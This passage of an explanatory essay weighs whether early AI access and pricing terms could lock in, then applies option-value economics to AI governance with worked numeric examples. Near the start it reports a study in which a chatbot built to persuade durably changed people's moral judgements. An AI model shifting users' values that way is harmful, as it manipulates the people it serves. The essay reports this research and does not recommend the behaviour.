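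Two studies suggest that a chatbot can change people's views when it is built to persuade, and that ordinary use does much less. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations with a chatbot designed to do so changed people's moral judgements, and the change persisted. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 people discuss 50 controversial topics, some of them with a chatbot, and their opinions barely shifted. Neither study covered years of daily use.

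Variety among people also seems to protect them. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups took turns revising stories. AI-only groups lost variety, while mixed groups of people and AI kept more of it. In the simulations for *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral assistant had more influence on groups of like-minded people than on mixed ones. If assistants mirror each user's politics, as the Brazilian study found, the more likely result is many separate echo chambers. That would be bad for other reasons, but it would not lock in a single belief.

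If a commercial default narrowed people's beliefs, those beliefs would have to stay narrow to shape the long-term future. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* suggests that a loop it calls "double stagnation" might keep them narrow. Institutions shape users, users shape the AI, and the AI shapes institutions, so a delay in one slows change in the others. The loop appeared in a simulation, and it would break whenever people switched to assistants that had learned from other sources.

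### Turnover, and what could stop it

Customers do switch between AI providers. Parekh points out that four years ago there was one chatbot that surprised the world. Anthropic's sales first passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. By the end of October, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion. Market shares on OpenRouter and the prices of OpenAI's smaller models have changed just as quickly. If early arrangements last only months, the wash-out objection fully applies to them.

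But companies are replaced faster than the business arrangements they share. Anthropic overtook OpenAI while also selling a monthly subscription at a similar price and training on consumers' conversations by default. Britain's licence fee began with radio and now pays for television. A funding model can survive a change of technology if newcomers adopt it, so turnover among firms is weaker evidence against lock-in than it first appears.

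Turnover could also slow, perhaps first because of the cost of competing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About half of that falls due by the end of 2030, or roughly $108 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic now takes in. Few newcomers could match such sums, and if one of the leaders failed to pay, the market might be left with fewer large suppliers. These commitments also push Anthropic to sell as widely as it can, which makes permanent restriction less likely.

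Faster research could stop turnover among the leading laboratories more abruptly. In 2026 a laboratory a few months behind could catch up with one good release. If AI did most of the research, and the forecasts for 2029 were even roughly right, the leader would gain ground every month, and no release by a rival would close the gap. A law that let only approved companies train or sell the strongest models could have a similar effect.

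MacAskill describes turnover ending in the more distant future, when civilisation has invented nearly everything it ever will. After that, no new product would disrupt the terms in force. These terms would differ from those of 2026, so today's defaults would matter only if each set of terms had shaped the next.

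## Deciding when some choices cannot be undone

Companies and governments must set access and pricing terms for AI before anyone knows which terms will last. Since the 1970s, economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which someone must either take an irreversible step now or wait and learn more.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a company is considering releasing a product that has an 80 percent chance of bringing society a gain of 100 and a 20 percent chance of causing a loss of 400. In a year, everyone will know which outcome to expect. Releasing the product now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0 on average. If the company waits, it can release the product after good news and drop it after bad news. Waiting reduces the gain from 100 to 90, so it is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 on average.

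Now suppose the company could withdraw the product after bad news, which would limit the loss to 20. Releasing it now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, slightly more than waiting. The odds and the gain are the same as before, but the loss is smaller because the release can be undone.

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) introduced the idea. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. In the example above, such a planner would value both release and cancellation at 0 and miss the gain of 72 from keeping the choice open.

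Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula that compares choosing after the news with choosing before it:

option value = E[max(release, cancel)] − max(E[release], E[cancel])

E is the average over the possible outcomes. Choosing after the news gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, and the best choice before the news gives 0, so the option value is 80. The year's delay loses 0.8 × 10 = 8, which leaves 72.

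Fisher shows that the same formula underlies the theory of business investment that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in 1994. Suppose a factory costs 800 to build and makes one item a year, which sells for 100 this year and for either 150 or 50 in every later year, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth 1,100 − 800 = 300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected value of about 386 in today's money, so it is better to wait even though building now looks profitable. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions an investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

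Option value can also be small. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes research by Bulte and colleagues on forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But this uncertainty mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates right, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

### When waiting does not help

Postponing a choice has value only if the person choosing learns something in the meantime. If the company in the example learned nothing during the year, it would face the same odds with a smaller gain, and releasing the product would be worth −8. The delay also must not close off options. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, combines the two conditions in one rule, which is to commit only when deferring would cost more than the expected value of the information.

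Competition can make waiting much less valuable. If there is a 75 percent chance that a competitor will immediately release the same product whatever the company does, waiting changes the outcome only 25 percent of the time, and its value to society falls from 72 to 18.

Competition also makes a company's interests differ from society's. Suppose the company would bear only 50 of the loss of 400, and waiting would reduce its gain from 100 to 80 because some customers would go elsewhere. Releasing the product now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70 to the company, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 80 = 64. The company would release it now, although society would do better if it waited.

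Users also lose the product's benefits during a delay. If the company can limit the loss to 20 by withdrawing the product, waiting is better only if the delay causes a loss of less than 5. If the company cannot withdraw the product, waiting is better until the delay has used up the whole gain of 100.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest claim about lost benefits. Bostrom compares developing AI far more capable than people to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because people now alive will otherwise die of age and disease. In the paper's models, accepting even a high chance of catastrophe is often best for people now alive. Bostrom cautions that the paper leaves out other important considerations, such as the impersonal case for reducing the risk of extinction.

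Sometimes harm builds up while people are still learning. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) give the example of asbestos, whose danger seems to depend on how long people are exposed. Studying an existing practice is therefore different from postponing a new one. If a legislature spends two years studying whether chatbot companies should train on conversations, the companies will have trained on another two years of conversations by the time the study ends.

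Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies both conditions to proposals to slow down AI development. In Gan's model, a laboratory must keep the monthly risk of losing control of its AI below a ceiling. It must also reach each milestone no more than 12 months late, or a rival would catch up. The final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. That would take about 17 months if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, and it has 30 months. If safety research were less than about 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both limits.

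Gan's numbers come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The model is still useful because it shows that supporters of delay have to explain what researchers would do with the extra time and how quickly that would reduce the danger, not just say that more time would be good.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a more general difficulty: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, 2025). By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive. He still thought control was possible, and favoured governance that adapts as evidence arrives.

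To add the dilemma to the example, suppose that if the company releases its product now, the cost of withdrawing it doubles each year as more people build on it. Suppose also that waiting reduces the gain by 10 for each year until the truth is known.

| Years until the truth is known | Cost of withdrawing by then | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 76 | 72 |
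| 2 | 40 | 72 | 64 |
| 3 | 80 | 64 | 56 |
| 4 | 160 | 48 | 48 |
| 5 | 320 | 16 | 40 |

Releasing now is better if we learn within three years whether the product is harmful, but waiting is better if that takes five. A product that is easy to withdraw today can therefore still be a bad risk if its harms take a long time to appear.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) lists two proposed ways out of the dilemma: flexible rules that can change quickly, and early attempts to predict where a technology will lead. The table suggests a third, which is to find out sooner. If close monitoring revealed the truth in two years instead of five, the value of releasing now would rise from 16 to 72.

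Regulators who wait for full information may get it too late to use it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool, which regulators may have to address before its full harm appears. India's regulator acted early in this way when it banned Free Basics after a year, before many people depended on it.

### Adopting a technology gradually

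Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. Some sectors cannot switch back. Society learns over time, and each year without a disaster lowers its estimate of the risk.

In their illustration, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance would fall to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent. Half of the sectors using the technology could not abandon it after a disaster, and the damage would be one to five times what a sector produces. The best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage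 points, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that brings faster growth can be adopted more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the possible damage also grows faster. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less. When the possible damage is small, the result reverses and faster growth speeds up adoption.

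In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They show that a "regulatory sandbox" can improve on leaving companies alone. Under the sandbox, sectors where the technology could do little harm may use it freely, while the rest must wait until a set date.

The slow timetable assumes that society can learn by watching, which Gans (2024) challenges in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Some harms appear only when many people use a product. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 100 a year but has a 35 percent chance of also causing damage of 400 a year, and people can find out only by using it. The first year has an expected loss of 40. But society can stop after that if it finds damage, so the second year is worth 0.65 × 100 = 65 on average, and the two years together are worth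 25. If society couldn't stop, the second year would also have an expected loss of 40, and adopting would be a mistake.

Gans is probably right about some harms, and Acemoglu and Lensman about others. A laboratory can test whether a model helps people make weapons, and waiting for the result does little harm compared with a mistake. But laboratory tests can't show in advance how ten years of daily chatbot use affects people's beliefs.

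A small trial can reveal harms that appear only in use. Suppose the company in the first example would learn nothing by waiting, but could learn the truth by offering its product to a tenth of its customers for a year. If the news is bad, the trial causes a loss of 40. If the news is good, the company loses only 9 of the gain, because a tenth of customers had the product from the start. The trial is worth 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 40 = 64.8, whereas waiting is worth nothing. The trial works only if a tenth of the customers are enough to reveal the harm and the harm does not spread beyond them.

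Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a similar conclusion for companies buying AI. In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Faster progress in AI can make a full commitment less attractive, because a system built around today's models captures only part of later improvements. Tewari is a venture investor, but advice to delay full deployment doesn't obviously favour AI sellers.

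Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by watching with learning by use. They recommend a cap on how far a technology can scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. In their model, this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows about the technology. It is also the only such policy the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. They leave open where to set the cap and who should decide.

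### The precaution that cannot be undone

Precautions can be irreversible too. *Regulatory real options*, from the think tank CGO, applies Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning to regulators and points out that governments rarely repeal regulations. If so, a regulator considering a permanent rule should wait for information for the same reason as the company in the example. The American tax exclusion for health insurance partly supports this argument, since it has outlived the conditions that made it important.

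This is a good argument against permanent rules made early, but a weak one against temporary rules. A government can make a rule easier to withdraw, and in the example, doing so changed the right decision from waiting to acting.

### Tools that keep a choice open

**Expiry dates.** An expiry date shifts the burden of finding a majority from people who want to repeal a law to people who want to keep it. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

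Legislatures can also renew a law out of habit. In November 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, the British Parliament passed emergency terrorism powers that would lapse after six months. It kept extending or re-enacting them until a permanent law replaced them in 2001.

Congress extended one section of the US Patriot Act several times while the government was secretly using it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. When the section came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it lapse and then passed a law that ended the bulk collection. An expiry date is much more useful if the law also requires the government to publish how it has used its powers.

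A review clause is weaker if skipping the review has no consequence. Under the Indian rule that ended Free Basics, the regulator "may" review the rule after two years, and the rule stayed in force after that date. The BBC's charter ends in 2027 whether or not anyone reviews it, so the government has to decide what to do about the licence fee.

A trial period is a real test only if it has an end date and someone has said beforehand what result would count as failure. Stockholm charged drivers for entering the city centre from January to July 2006, and traffic fell by about a fifth. The charge then stopped, and in September, having experienced the city with and without it, residents narrowly voted to keep it. By contrast, OpenAI's test of ads in ChatGPT simply continued.

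Opt-in rules keep more choices open than opt-out rules, because a company can start training on people's data later but cannot undo training it has already done. They offer less protection when the company profits from consent. Since 2010, for example, American banks have needed customers' permission to charge overdraft fees on everyday card payments. Most customers did not give it, but those who overdrew most often, and so paid the most in fees, were much more likely to agree.

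Announcing a price change in advance gives customers time to object, as it did with OpenAI's planned cut to the $200 plan. Putting an end date on a cheap offer discourages customers from treating the low price as normal, but it doesn't stop them from depending on the product, as American agencies found when their $1 deals expired.

Portability and staged release serve the same purpose, by making it cheaper to leave a supplier or to stop a release partway.

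### Working through a decision

The same reasoning can be applied to a real choice, even when the numbers are rough.

1. Separate the parts of the choice by how hard they are to undo, and judge each one on its own. With a data policy, for example, that means judging the collection of data apart from training on it.
2. Estimate the cost of withdrawing at the time when the harm would become visible, which may be much higher than the cost today. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* advises counting reversibility as a matter of degree, including how far the effects would fade without any action.
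3. Name what a delay would teach, who would find it out, and by when. If nobody can answer, waiting probably has little value.
4. Check whether a rival's actions or lost benefits would use up the advantage of waiting.
5. Look for a smaller or temporary version that would teach as much.

People often disagree about the probability of harm, but they can calculate how high it would have to be to change the decision. In the first example, if the company cannot withdraw the product, releasing it now is better only if the chance of harm is below about 2.4 percent. If the company can withdraw it for a loss of 20, the threshold rises to a third. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 30 percent should therefore both wait if the product cannot be withdrawn, and both release it now if it can be withdrawn at that loss.
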